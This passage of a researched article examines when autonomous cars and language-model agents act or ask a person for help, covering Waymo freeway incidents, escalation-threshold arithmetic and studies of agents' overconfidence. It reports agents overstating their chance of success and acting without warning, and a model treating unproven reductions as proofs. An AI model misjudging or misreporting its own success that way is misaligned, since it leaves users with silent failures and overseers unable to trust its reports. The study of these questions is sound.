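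Police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions that evening. A car with strong information that it is in a blackout might treat such a junction as a four-way stop and go on its turn, against the officer's signal. Before the change, it might have asked for help instead. Every car in the region gets the same marker, so a misleading one could lead cars across the fleet to make the same mistake, just as the dark signals led them to ask the same question.

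Whether Waymo has struck the right balance depends on how many of the old requests were necessary, and the company may not know. Waymo says in a footnote to its filing that without expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain in every case whether the car needed the help it got.

### The freeways: did the cars ask at all?

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

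No public evidence or statement indicates whether any of the three cars on Route 101 asked for help. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* gives the regulator's reasons as repeated entries into work zones where people and equipment were present. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes Waymo as saying the closure incident involved no injuries or collisions. Neither account mentions remote assistance.

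Earlier incidents of the same kind are the best clue. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones on six occasions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was going on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, gives two causes that could occur together: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards.

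Neither cause would be likely to prompt a request for help. A car that doesn't recognise a closure has no reason to send one, and a car that ranks the hazards wrongly may not detect any uncertainty in its ranking. If the November cars failed in the same way, they did so without requesting help, and adding more assistants in a control room would not have caught the failures. This is an inference from a report about different incidents and older software.

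One account from May suggests the opposite. According to SFist (2026), a passenger filmed a Waymo car speeding through a freeway work zone, and the passenger's second video showed that a remote operator had taken over just before. Waymo paused freeway driving that week but didn't link the pause to any specific incident. It also says its assistants only advise, which doesn't fit with a takeover. If a person was involved, this case should be grouped with the one in Austin.

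Waymo's changes after May included better recognition of work zones, lower speeds when a car detects that it may be in one, and more scope for remote assistance once a car has entered one. Slowing down at a possible work zone is useful because it requires neither certainty nor a person, but the car must still detect signs of one. Waymo also began to identify planned closures in advance, which works more like a written limit. Freeway rides in California and Arizona returned in late July and early August (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*), but three months later the cars were in a closure again.

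The three cars made the mistake together because they run the same software and had nearly the same view. If the first car in a line misreads the cones, the second is likely to misread them too. Three human drivers might also follow each other into a closure, but one of them might stop to question it.

In the incident on Interstate 280, by contrast, the car did seem to waver. Officers were holding back traffic while crews cleared debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated, until an officer swerved to close it. The hesitation might be a sign of low confidence, but there is no report that the car asked for help. The highway patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

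California responded by stopping Waymo's freeway rides. The cars can't misjudge this limit, because a car can tell from its map whether a road is a freeway even if it misreads cones. But the limit also rules out every freeway trip that would have gone well, and by its own count Waymo was getting through construction zones safely more than 10,000 times a day in May. The company stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. To resume them in California, it has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

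### The crash record

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. TechSpot gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo itself reports larger reductions, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones.

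This does not conflict with the incidents, which all happened after the institute's data end. The bus in Austin and the closure on Route 101 would not have appeared in the data anyway, because nobody crashed. A low crash rate is good evidence that the cars generally drive well, but much weaker evidence that they ask for help when they should, since a car can miss a closure many times before it hits anything.

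Evaluating requests for help would require knowing how often the cars send them, how often they need to, and how often the answers are right. Markey asked all seven companies how often their cars send requests, and School Bus Fleet reports that all of them refused to say.

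## How does a language-model agent decide whether to act or escalate?

Waymo's engineers built a channel for cars to send questions to remote assistants, and an AI agent needs a similar channel. A language model produces text, and the software around it treats some of that text as commands to use a tool. One such tool lets Claude ask the user questions. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude, the model can send up to four questions at a time, each with two to four suggested answers, and the agent then pauses until someone replies.

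At each step, an agent chooses between asking for help and the other actions it could take. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) argue in *Act or Escalate?* that every action an agent takes contains an implicit decision not to escalate. An agent that picks three seconds as the cut-off for a "quick" pit stop and runs its query has decided not to ask, even if asking never comes up in its reasoning.

### What makes an agent more or less likely to ask

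A developer can accidentally prevent a Claude agent from asking clarifying questions. This happens if the developer restricts the agent to a list of tools, for example so that it can only read files, and leaves the question tool off the list. Subagents, which a main agent starts to do part of a job, don't have the question tool. A subagent that receives the pit-stop query can at most mention the problem in the work it hands back.

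An agent's instructions also affect whether it acts or asks. Under a sample prompt in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, the model should make reasonable assumptions and ask only when missing information "would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk". This rule is based on the consequences of not asking, but it sets no numerical threshold, so the model has to judge what counts as meaningful.

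Training also affects when an agent asks for help. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of the effect. Across 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), obtain a password or other access (12%) and get approval (11%).

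None of those reasons is doubt about the agent's ability to do the work. The figures are rough because Claude itself categorized the stops. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### The three parts of the decision

To escalate well, an agent has to notice a possible problem, estimate its chance of being right if it carries on, and weigh the harm of a mistake against the inconvenience of asking. It can fail at any of these steps. In the pit-stop example, it might not notice that "quick" has no definition. It might notice but be 90% confident in a cut-off that only half of users would accept. Or it might correctly estimate a 50% chance of being right and run the query anyway, because it treats a wrong number as harmless.

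A model can notice some problems more easily than others. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, separates ambiguous inputs from novel ones. An input is ambiguous if the model can't recover the right answer from it, perhaps because a detail is missing. More training data may not help. For example, other people's queries, however many, wouldn't reveal what this user means by "quick".

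A novel input is unlike anything in the training data. Many standard models learn how inputs relate to answers without learning which inputs are common, so their confidence can be high on an input they have no basis for judging. An agent that edits code in a company's private programming language could have this problem. If it doesn't notice, it will decide whether to act or escalate using a confidence estimate that is far too high.

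### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the agent has an estimate, and call its chance of being right *p*. If it acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so acting costs on average:

(1 − *p*) × cost of an error

Escalating costs the person's time, whether or not the agent would have been right. Asking is the cheaper choice when the time costs less than the average error, and rearranging that condition gives the escalation threshold:

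escalate if *p* < 1 − (cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error)

If a question takes the user 5 minutes to answer and a wrong query takes 20 minutes to find and fix, the threshold is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. An agent that estimates an 80% chance that its query is right would therefore run it. If the mistake took 100 minutes to fix, the threshold would be 95%, and the agent would have to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold gives a lower average loss, provided the agent's estimates are correct.

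The idea of letting a machine reject a case instead of guessing comes from machines that read printed characters, some of which were too worn or smudged to identify. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated reading them as a problem of minimising expected loss. The machine could reject a character, leaving it for a slower process such as a human reader. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then showed how errors and rejections trade off under the best possible rule.

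Chow's rule requires only knowing whether the machine's chance of being right is above a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection that is a fifth as bad as an error, which puts the threshold at 80%. The decision is then the same whether the chance of being right is 88% or 96%.

The formula also assumes that the person always gives the right answer. If the person is right only 90% of the time, a rule in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) lowers the 75% threshold to 65%.

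### What a wrong estimate costs

If a question counts as a loss of 1 unit and an error as a loss of 4, the threshold is again 75%. Suppose an agent gets 60% of a certain kind of task right but estimates its chance of success at 80%. Because its estimate is above the threshold, it acts. The average loss is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units per task, compared with 1 for asking. Over 100 tasks, the user loses 160 units instead of 100 and gets 40 wrong results without warning.

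Underconfidence also leads to avoidable losses. An agent that is right 90% of the time but estimates 70% keeps asking for help, which loses 1 unit per task, when acting would lose only 0.4 on average. An agent that is right 60% of the time and estimates 70% is overconfident by ten points, but it loses nothing from the error because it still asks, which is the right choice at either accuracy.

An error in the estimate does harm when it changes whether the agent acts or escalates. If the threshold is 75%, an agent that overestimates its chance of success by 20 points on every task will escalate only when its true chance is below 55%, and will wrongly act on all the tasks between 55% and 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the average cost rises as this kind of constant bias grows.

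Long before language-model agents existed, *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong. It proposed a separate threshold for each class of image, which can compensate when a system overestimates the probability of one class and underestimates that of another.

### Do models act on their confidence?

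A language model might give a confidence figure when asked but not use it when choosing what to do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,000 four-choice factual questions. They first required the models to answer every question and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions again with an option to decline.

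GPT-4o declined to answer 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence in its answers predicted which questions it would decline far better than their difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or decline when that confidence was about 77%, though this figure may partly reflect the prompt's wording, which urged caution ("better to be safe than sorry").

To check that confidence was the cause, the researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, that distinguished confident answers from doubtful ones. They then added or subtracted that pattern while the model worked. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they pushed it furthest towards doubt and 7.0% when they pushed it furthest towards confidence. This is strong evidence that the model's choice depends on something like an internal estimate.

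Instructing the models to use a different threshold worked less well. In another test, the researchers told the models to answer only above a stated level of confidence. GPT-4o adjusted to the stated level, but only loosely. When told to answer above 46% confidence, it still declined about half the time when its confidence was 80%. Gemma's answers barely changed until the researchers reworded the prompt.

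The result fits the division between estimating and weighing. Kumaran and colleagues found both steps in all four models they analysed, though the models differed widely in their thresholds for declining. These are not the newest models, and declining a quiz question is simpler than stopping halfway through a coding job.

### Eight models with different thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured those differences on decisions closer to office work. They tested eight models, two from each of four families, on cases taken from records of what people had done. Each model had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether reviewers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

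Each case took two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a sentence giving the accuracy of a simple rule, for instance that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model then made a prediction and explained it in one sentence. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose either to implement it or to escalate the case to a person. The researchers ran 250 cases for most conditions.

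Supplying the accuracy figure let the researchers study how each model weighed errors against questions separately from how it estimated accuracy. They plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy, fitted a straight line and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below applies the formula in reverse to show how much worse an error would have to be than a question for that threshold to be the right one.

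| Model | Implicit threshold | Right if an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times as much |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times as much |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times as much |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times as much |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times as much |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No ratio |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times as much |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No ratio |

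A threshold over 100% means the fitted line never fell to one half, so the model would escalate most cases even when given a perfect rule, which no cost ratio justifies.

The other thresholds aren't wrong in themselves, because nobody had told the models how serious an error would be, but a developer couldn't have guessed them. The smaller Qwen model escalated less readily than the larger one, while the smaller GPT-5 model escalated far more readily than the larger one. A company that moved an agent from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini, perhaps just to get better predictions, would also have changed its escalation policy from one suited to serious errors to one suited to minor ones.

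The pattern did not hold for a fifth set of cases, which asked whom an autonomous vehicle should save in a crash. The six models tested on these dilemmas escalated at least 68% of the time, and the accuracy figure made little difference.

### How accurate the models took themselves to be

The researchers then removed the accuracy figure, so that each model had to rely on its own estimate. They inferred that estimate from how often the model escalated. If a model escalated 30% of cases without a figure and 30% when the figure was 85%, they took its estimate of its own accuracy to be 85%.

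By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations (66%) of model and type of case, such as applicants with high credit scores. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The inference is indirect, and some of the curves it relies on were uneven, so the individual numbers are less reliable than the overall tendency toward overconfidence.

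Averages also hid large errors. GPT-5-mini's self-estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but they were as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. An agent like this would interrupt people about loans it could handle and misclassify comments without asking anyone. A single threshold can't correct both errors, though separate thresholds for loans and comments might help.

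A model's confidence was a poor predictor of how readily it escalated. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, but was among the models most reluctant to act. Predicting an agent's behaviour therefore requires measuring its self-estimates and its threshold for acting separately.

### Stating the cost of an error

If a model's threshold doesn't suit the job, the obvious remedy is to tell the model how bad an error is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence to the prompt in which they described a wrong answer as four times as bad as escalating. They also gave two models more room to reason before deciding. They counted how often each model made the right choice for a 75% threshold. Every version of the prompt included the accuracy figure.

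| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The top row is a little unfair to the models, since the researchers scored them against a cost ratio they hadn't been given. The second row is more informative because Qwen3.5-9B had the accuracy and the cost ratio in its prompt, the only inputs to the formula, and its decisions still hardly improved. Extra reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less. It needed both the cost ratio and extra reasoning to make better decisions. Even then it chose wrongly in about one in five cases, and the runs with extra reasoning covered only 50 cases per condition.

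Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had less success. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, they gave ten models exam questions, with one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident if the penalty is 3 points, and more than 99% confident if it is 100. But the models hardly declined more often as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

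Both studies tested GPT-5-mini, but its decisions changed with the stated costs only in the first. In that study, it was given an accuracy figure and made its decision in a separate turn, after committing to a prediction. Wang and colleagues gave it no figure and asked for its answer, confidence and decision together. Either difference could explain why the results differed.

Wang and colleagues also applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves, instead of leaving the weighing to the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this improved every model's score at high penalties. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty.

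But all ten models still scored below zero, the score a system would have received for declining every question. The arithmetic was now right, but it used confidence estimates that were still much too high. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 58 points on average.

### Training a model to do the arithmetic

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got much better decisions by training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. Each example converted the accuracy given in the prompt to an error rate, multiplied it by the cost ratio, and compared the result with 1, the cost of asking. At 91% accuracy, a cost ratio of 4 gives 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, so the model should act, while a ratio of 20 gives 1.8, so it should escalate.

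Training covered hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments, with six cost ratios from 2 to 50, while film ratings were held back for testing. The trained model made the right decision in 98% to 100% of cases in every test. It scored 100% on the film ratings, so it had learned a method it could apply to a new subject. It also handled different wordings of the costs.

The researchers then took the accuracy figure out of the prompt. The model followed the same steps but made up the missing number, usually between 75% and 85%. It still multiplied correctly, and its decisions were right about 84% of the time on hotel bookings and loans.

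The average depends on the mix of cost ratios, so a modest decline can be misleading. Suppose a model assumed it was 80% likely to be right in every case. It would act at ratios of 2 and 4, where the threshold is below 80%, and escalate at ratios of 8 and above. It would treat every loan applicant the same, yet its decisions would often be right, because at a ratio of 50 the threshold is 98% and almost every case should go to a person.

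At a ratio of 4, the 75% threshold is close to these cases' actual accuracies, so the decision depends on telling the cases apart. At this ratio, the trained model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with an average of 50% for a coin toss.

Training had therefore corrected how the model weighed the consequences of acting or escalating, but had not changed how it estimated accuracy. The accuracy figure served as the equivalent of a car's rain sensor, and the trained model as the equivalent of the car's monitor. If the rain sensor failed, the car would register a fault and issue a takeover request, whereas the model, when it lacked an accuracy figure, assumed a plausible one and carried on.

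The method is therefore useful when someone can supply a measured accuracy rate for the agent. A lender with thousands of past decisions could work out how often its agent is right about each type of applicant and put that number in the prompt. A one-off coding task may have no comparable record, so the agent would have to rely on its own estimate.

### From one choice to a whole task

All the predictions in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study were choices between two options, with a known right answer and fixed penalties. A coding agent has many more options. It can run a test before deciding, make a change that is easy to undo, or finish the work and flag an assumption. Any of these might be better than acting blindly or interrupting someone. The agent also rarely knows how serious a mistake would be, since a wrong pit-stop count could be trivial in a casual chat and embarrassing in a published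 report.

People may also be less useful than the formula assumes. A hotel manager who receives an escalated booking doesn't know whether the guest will cancel and may not predict it much better than the model does.

Most of the eight models were small, and newer ones may be better at weighing the consequences of acting or escalating. A bigger limitation is that each case involved a single decision. Suppose an agent asks for help only when its chance of being right on the next step is below 75%. If a task takes 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the agent never asks. But if one wrong step ruins the result, its chance of success is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, which is below the threshold. To escalate at the right time, the agent would have to estimate its chance of completing the whole task, which agents tend to overestimate.

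## Can agents predict which tasks they will fail?

Coding agents are only slightly better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they are to complete them, and they expect to succeed far more often than they do. Agents judge their own success better at the end of a web search, when they can often tell a wrong answer from a right one.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", and showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, adapted the measure to agents as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". To estimate P(IS), the model has to judge whether a long run of file edits, commands and tests will end in a working repair, rather than whether it knows a fact such as the capital of France.

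### How to score a set of estimates

Before attempting ten tasks, an agent gives five of them a 90% chance of success and the other five a 30% chance. It completes three of the first five and two of the others.

Overconfidence is the mean estimate minus the success rate. The mean estimate here was 60% and the agent completed 50% of the tasks, so it was overconfident by 10 percentage points.

That figure hides some of the error. The agent was too optimistic about one group and too pessimistic about the other, and the two mistakes partly cancel out. Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents this. It puts tasks with similar estimates into groups, takes the gap between estimate and success rate in each group, ignores whether the gap is up or down, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of each group. The first group has a gap of 30 points (90% against 60%) and the other a gap of 10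 (30% against 40%):

(5/10 × 30) + (5/10 × 10) = 20 points, or 0.20

AUROC measures discrimination. It ignores the size of the estimates and looks only at their order, by comparing every success with every failure. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. The success had the higher estimate in 9 pairs, the failure had it in 4, and the estimates tied in 12. A tie counts as half:

(9 + 12 ÷ 2) ÷ 25 = 0.60

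Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the agent had assigned 60% confidence to the first group and 40% to the other, its overconfidence and ECE would both have been zero. Its AUROC would still have been 0.60, because the order of the two groups would not have changed.

### Coding agents before and after the work

In a study published in February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues took 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to about 107 lines of code across four files on average. For each task, one agent wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code), and separate agents running on the same model estimated the chance of success. One made its estimate before the work began, from the task description and the existing code, and another after seeing the finished patch. The estimating agents could read files but not run the tests.

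| Model | Tasks solved | Mean estimate before | Mean estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The overconfidence is far too large to be explained by chance in which tasks the researchers sampled. Gemini's estimates of its chance of success before starting work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate some tasks as more likely to succeed than others.

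The AUROCs are much less certain. The 95% confidence interval is 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude's 0.64 and 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT's 0.62. A sample of 100 tasks, with as few as 22 successes, is too small to show whether discrimination is useless or fairly good.

The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for tasks that failed were at 70% or above, while only 11% of the estimates for tasks that succeeded were below 30%. An agent that asked for help only when its estimate was below 70% would not have asked on any of those overconfident failures, so the user would have seen many failures without warning and comparatively few needless interruptions.

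All three models were slightly worse at ranking tasks after seeing the patch than before starting work. None of the differences is statistically significant, but the lack of improvement is still surprising, because the reviewer sees both the task description and the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard. For example, on a task involving dark mode in the web browser qutebrowser, the agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success, because it might not find the exact name of a setting without outside documentation. The reviewer saw a tidy patch with sensible-looking logic and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

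### Doubt that carries no information

Other agents read the record of the work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, and their confidence in its success usually fell as it progressed. Claude's mean estimate went from 58% to 37% to 17%, which was lower than its real success rate. GPT's went from 67% to 63% to 47%.

Confidence did not fall faster on the tasks that were going to fail, so a drop in confidence would make a poor trigger for escalation. The average estimates for tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed stayed within 5 points of each other throughout, and Claude's confidence fell slightly further on the tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). A user who asked for a warning whenever Claude's confidence dropped sharply would have received one on most tasks, whether or not Claude went on to solve them. Gemini was a partial exception. Its AUROC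 rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, although its mean estimate was then still 80%.

### Asking a reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also changed the reviewer's instructions so that it had to look for bugs before giving its estimate. One patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, added a single line so that searches would return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it followed the data further and correctly found that another function would drop the identifier before the user saw it.

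Calibration improved for every model. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But when about seven patches in ten fail, any instruction that lowers a reviewer's estimates of success will improve its calibration, even if the reviewer finds no bugs. To separate this general lowering from better bug detection, the researchers compared how far the estimates fell on good patches and on bad ones.

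GPT's estimates fell by about 11 or 12 points on both bad and good patches, so the instruction only made them more pessimistic. Claude's fell by 16 points on bad patches and 8 on good ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. Their AUROCs rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini. This looks like a real improvement in detecting bad patches, though neither difference was statistically significant, and the review cost more than twice as much ($0.52 a task instead of $0.23).

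Agreement among several models was little evidence that their predictions were right. Before the work, the three models agreed on whether a task would pass or fail 87% of the time, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. They agreed so often because all three were too optimistic about success. With the bug-hunting instruction, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those, which is still too low to justify leaving a patch unread.

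### Sensible choices from bad estimates

An overconfident agent might still behave well if it didn't act on its estimates or if it learned from its failures. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) tested both possibilities in three experiments.

The first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench. Each model was warned that a wrong prediction could lead to "a very costly mistake", then estimated its chance of solving each task in one attempt. It then tried to solve the task separately. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models predicted their own success no better than weaker ones. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in general capability, and AUROC, which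 measures how well a model ranks the tasks, appeared to rise. Most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

This is the study's best evidence that self-assessment can improve along with general ability, but it comes from one family of models and from single-step tasks. The researchers also had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model that can reason at length may solve a short task before predicting whether it will succeed.

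In the next experiment, the model played a contractor and received nine offers in a row, each for one Python task. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and a declined offer cost nothing. The model was able to solve half of the tasks, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. It could see the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers ran 512 of these sequences.

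GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its AUROC had not improved, so it had become choosier without getting better at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones. Being choosier can raise profit on its own. If a contractor faces 100 offers, 50 of them feasible, and takes the 50 it rates highest, even weak discrimination might give it 32 feasible tasks and 18 impossible ones, for a profit of $14 instead of the zero it would make by taking all 100.

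No model fully adjusted its predictions to its past results. After a run of contracts in which they could do only half of the tasks, all of the models still predicted success on more than half.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices followed from their estimates. For each model, and for each level of profit so far, they looked for a single cut-off in the estimated chance of success that would separate accepted offers from declined ones. These cut-offs reproduced nearly all of the decisions. When gains and losses are equal, a contractor who cares only about average profit should accept any offer with an estimated chance above 50%, but the models were cautious and generally required more. Their choices were roughly rational given what they believed about their chances, so the problem was the estimates. Requiring 70% confidence is prudent, but it doesn't protect a contractor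 who feels 85% confident about work that it gets right half the time.

This is compatible with the finding by Wang and colleagues that models hardly declined more exam questions as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, because every contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Barkan and colleagues showed that each model applied its threshold consistently, but they didn't test whether it would have raised the threshold if a mistake had cost $20. They also calculated from each threshold how much the model valued extra profit, and found that every model preferred more profit to less. Any threshold between 0% and 100% implies this preference, so that part of the test could not have failed. Since the models applied their thresholds consistently, better estimates should improve their decisions when the stakes are fixed. When the stakes vary from task to task, someone may still have to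 weigh them for the model.

The last experiment tested ten models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after every tool call. All of the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models gathered information about each problem. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so they got better at ranking tasks by likelihood of success at first, then became worse at it than when they started. Most of the OpenAI models improved at ranking as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

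Confidence rose during the work in this experiment but fell in Kaddour and colleagues' study. The agents here rated their own work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read a half-finished record of a harder task. Either the separate agent or the harder task might explain the different results. For someone designing an escalation rule, this means that whether confidence rises or falls may depend on which agent is asked and how.

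### Why ranking matters more than calibration

Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of its finished patches, and ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. This may overstate the improvement if the same 100 tasks were used both to fit the correction and to score it. The correction makes the estimates more realistic but keeps them in the same order, so AUROC, which depends only on the order, stays at 0.58.

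The corrected estimates would cluster around 35% instead of 73%. With a threshold of 75%, the agent, which used to let most of its bad patches through, would send nearly every patch to a person. The user would learn that this agent needs supervision on tasks like these, but not which 35 of the 100 patches are fine.

A simple model shows how much a better ranking would help. Assume that the estimates for successes form a bell curve, and that the estimates for failures form another of the same width, centred lower. AUROC then fixes the distance *d* between the two centres, in standard deviations:

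*d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An AUROC of 0.64 puts the centres 0.51 apart, and 0.90 puts them 1.81 apart. If the user will tolerate needless questions on 20% of the tasks that would have succeeded, the threshold sits 0.84 below the centre of the successes, and the share of failures that it catches is:

Φ(*d* − 0.84)

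For every 100 tasks that would have failed, that gives:

| AUROC | Failures escalated | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.58 | 29 | 71 |
| 0.64 | 37 | 63 |
| 0.71 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.85 | 73 | 27 |
| 0.90 | 83 | 17 |

At a discrimination score of 0.64, the highest for any single estimate in the February study, almost two-thirds of the failures go undetected. To catch 83% of them, the agent would have to ask about roughly two-thirds of the tasks it could have done alone. Better calibration would not change these figures, because the formula doesn't include it. The figures are only a guide, because the formula assumes that estimates follow bell curves. Real estimates don't, and Gemini's clustered near 100%.

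### Models from the second half of 2026

Newer models have replaced the ones in both coding studies, and the evidence on their successors is mixed. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in August 2026 from geometric analysis, a field of mathematics that uses calculus to study shapes. The model was told to pick only problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to estimate its chance for each. It then worked on them until 1 September. The researchers set aside 13 that someone had already solved or that had faulty wording.

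On the remaining 87 open problems, the model's estimated chance of success averaged 62%, or about 54 solutions. In three weeks it solved 9, or 10%, each with a computer-checked proof. That is a remarkable result, but the model overestimated its success rate by 51 points. Its estimates would have scored better for accuracy if it had answered 50% every time.

The model's ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the ranking to decide where to start, but the percentages were unreliable. The conjecture that the model rated highest, at 90%, is still open. The model had reduced it to inequalities that it couldn't prove. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly treated plausible reductions like this as full proofs, which is much the same mistake that the reviewer made with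 the tidy dark-mode patch.

With only nine successes, some of which shared a method, the AUROC could easily have come out higher or lower. The overconfidence is probably also worse than it would be on work that a user assigns, because the model chose the problems itself based on their estimates. When estimates are rough, the most promising options tend to be overestimated.

A closely related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked almost perfectly calibrated on a different task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared how well models tell AI-made portraits from real ones. Some of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident by as much as 29 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by 0.1. Good calibration on one kind of task evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. Even in this test, GPT-5.6 Sol's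 confidence averaged only 8.5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. That difference was larger than any June model's, but it leaves little room to set a confidence threshold.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) tested agents on tasks closer to everyday agent work, which they carried out by typing commands into a computer's terminal. GLM-5.2, a strong model with downloadable weights, overestimated its success by 13 points on one set of tasks and by 15 on a harder set. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

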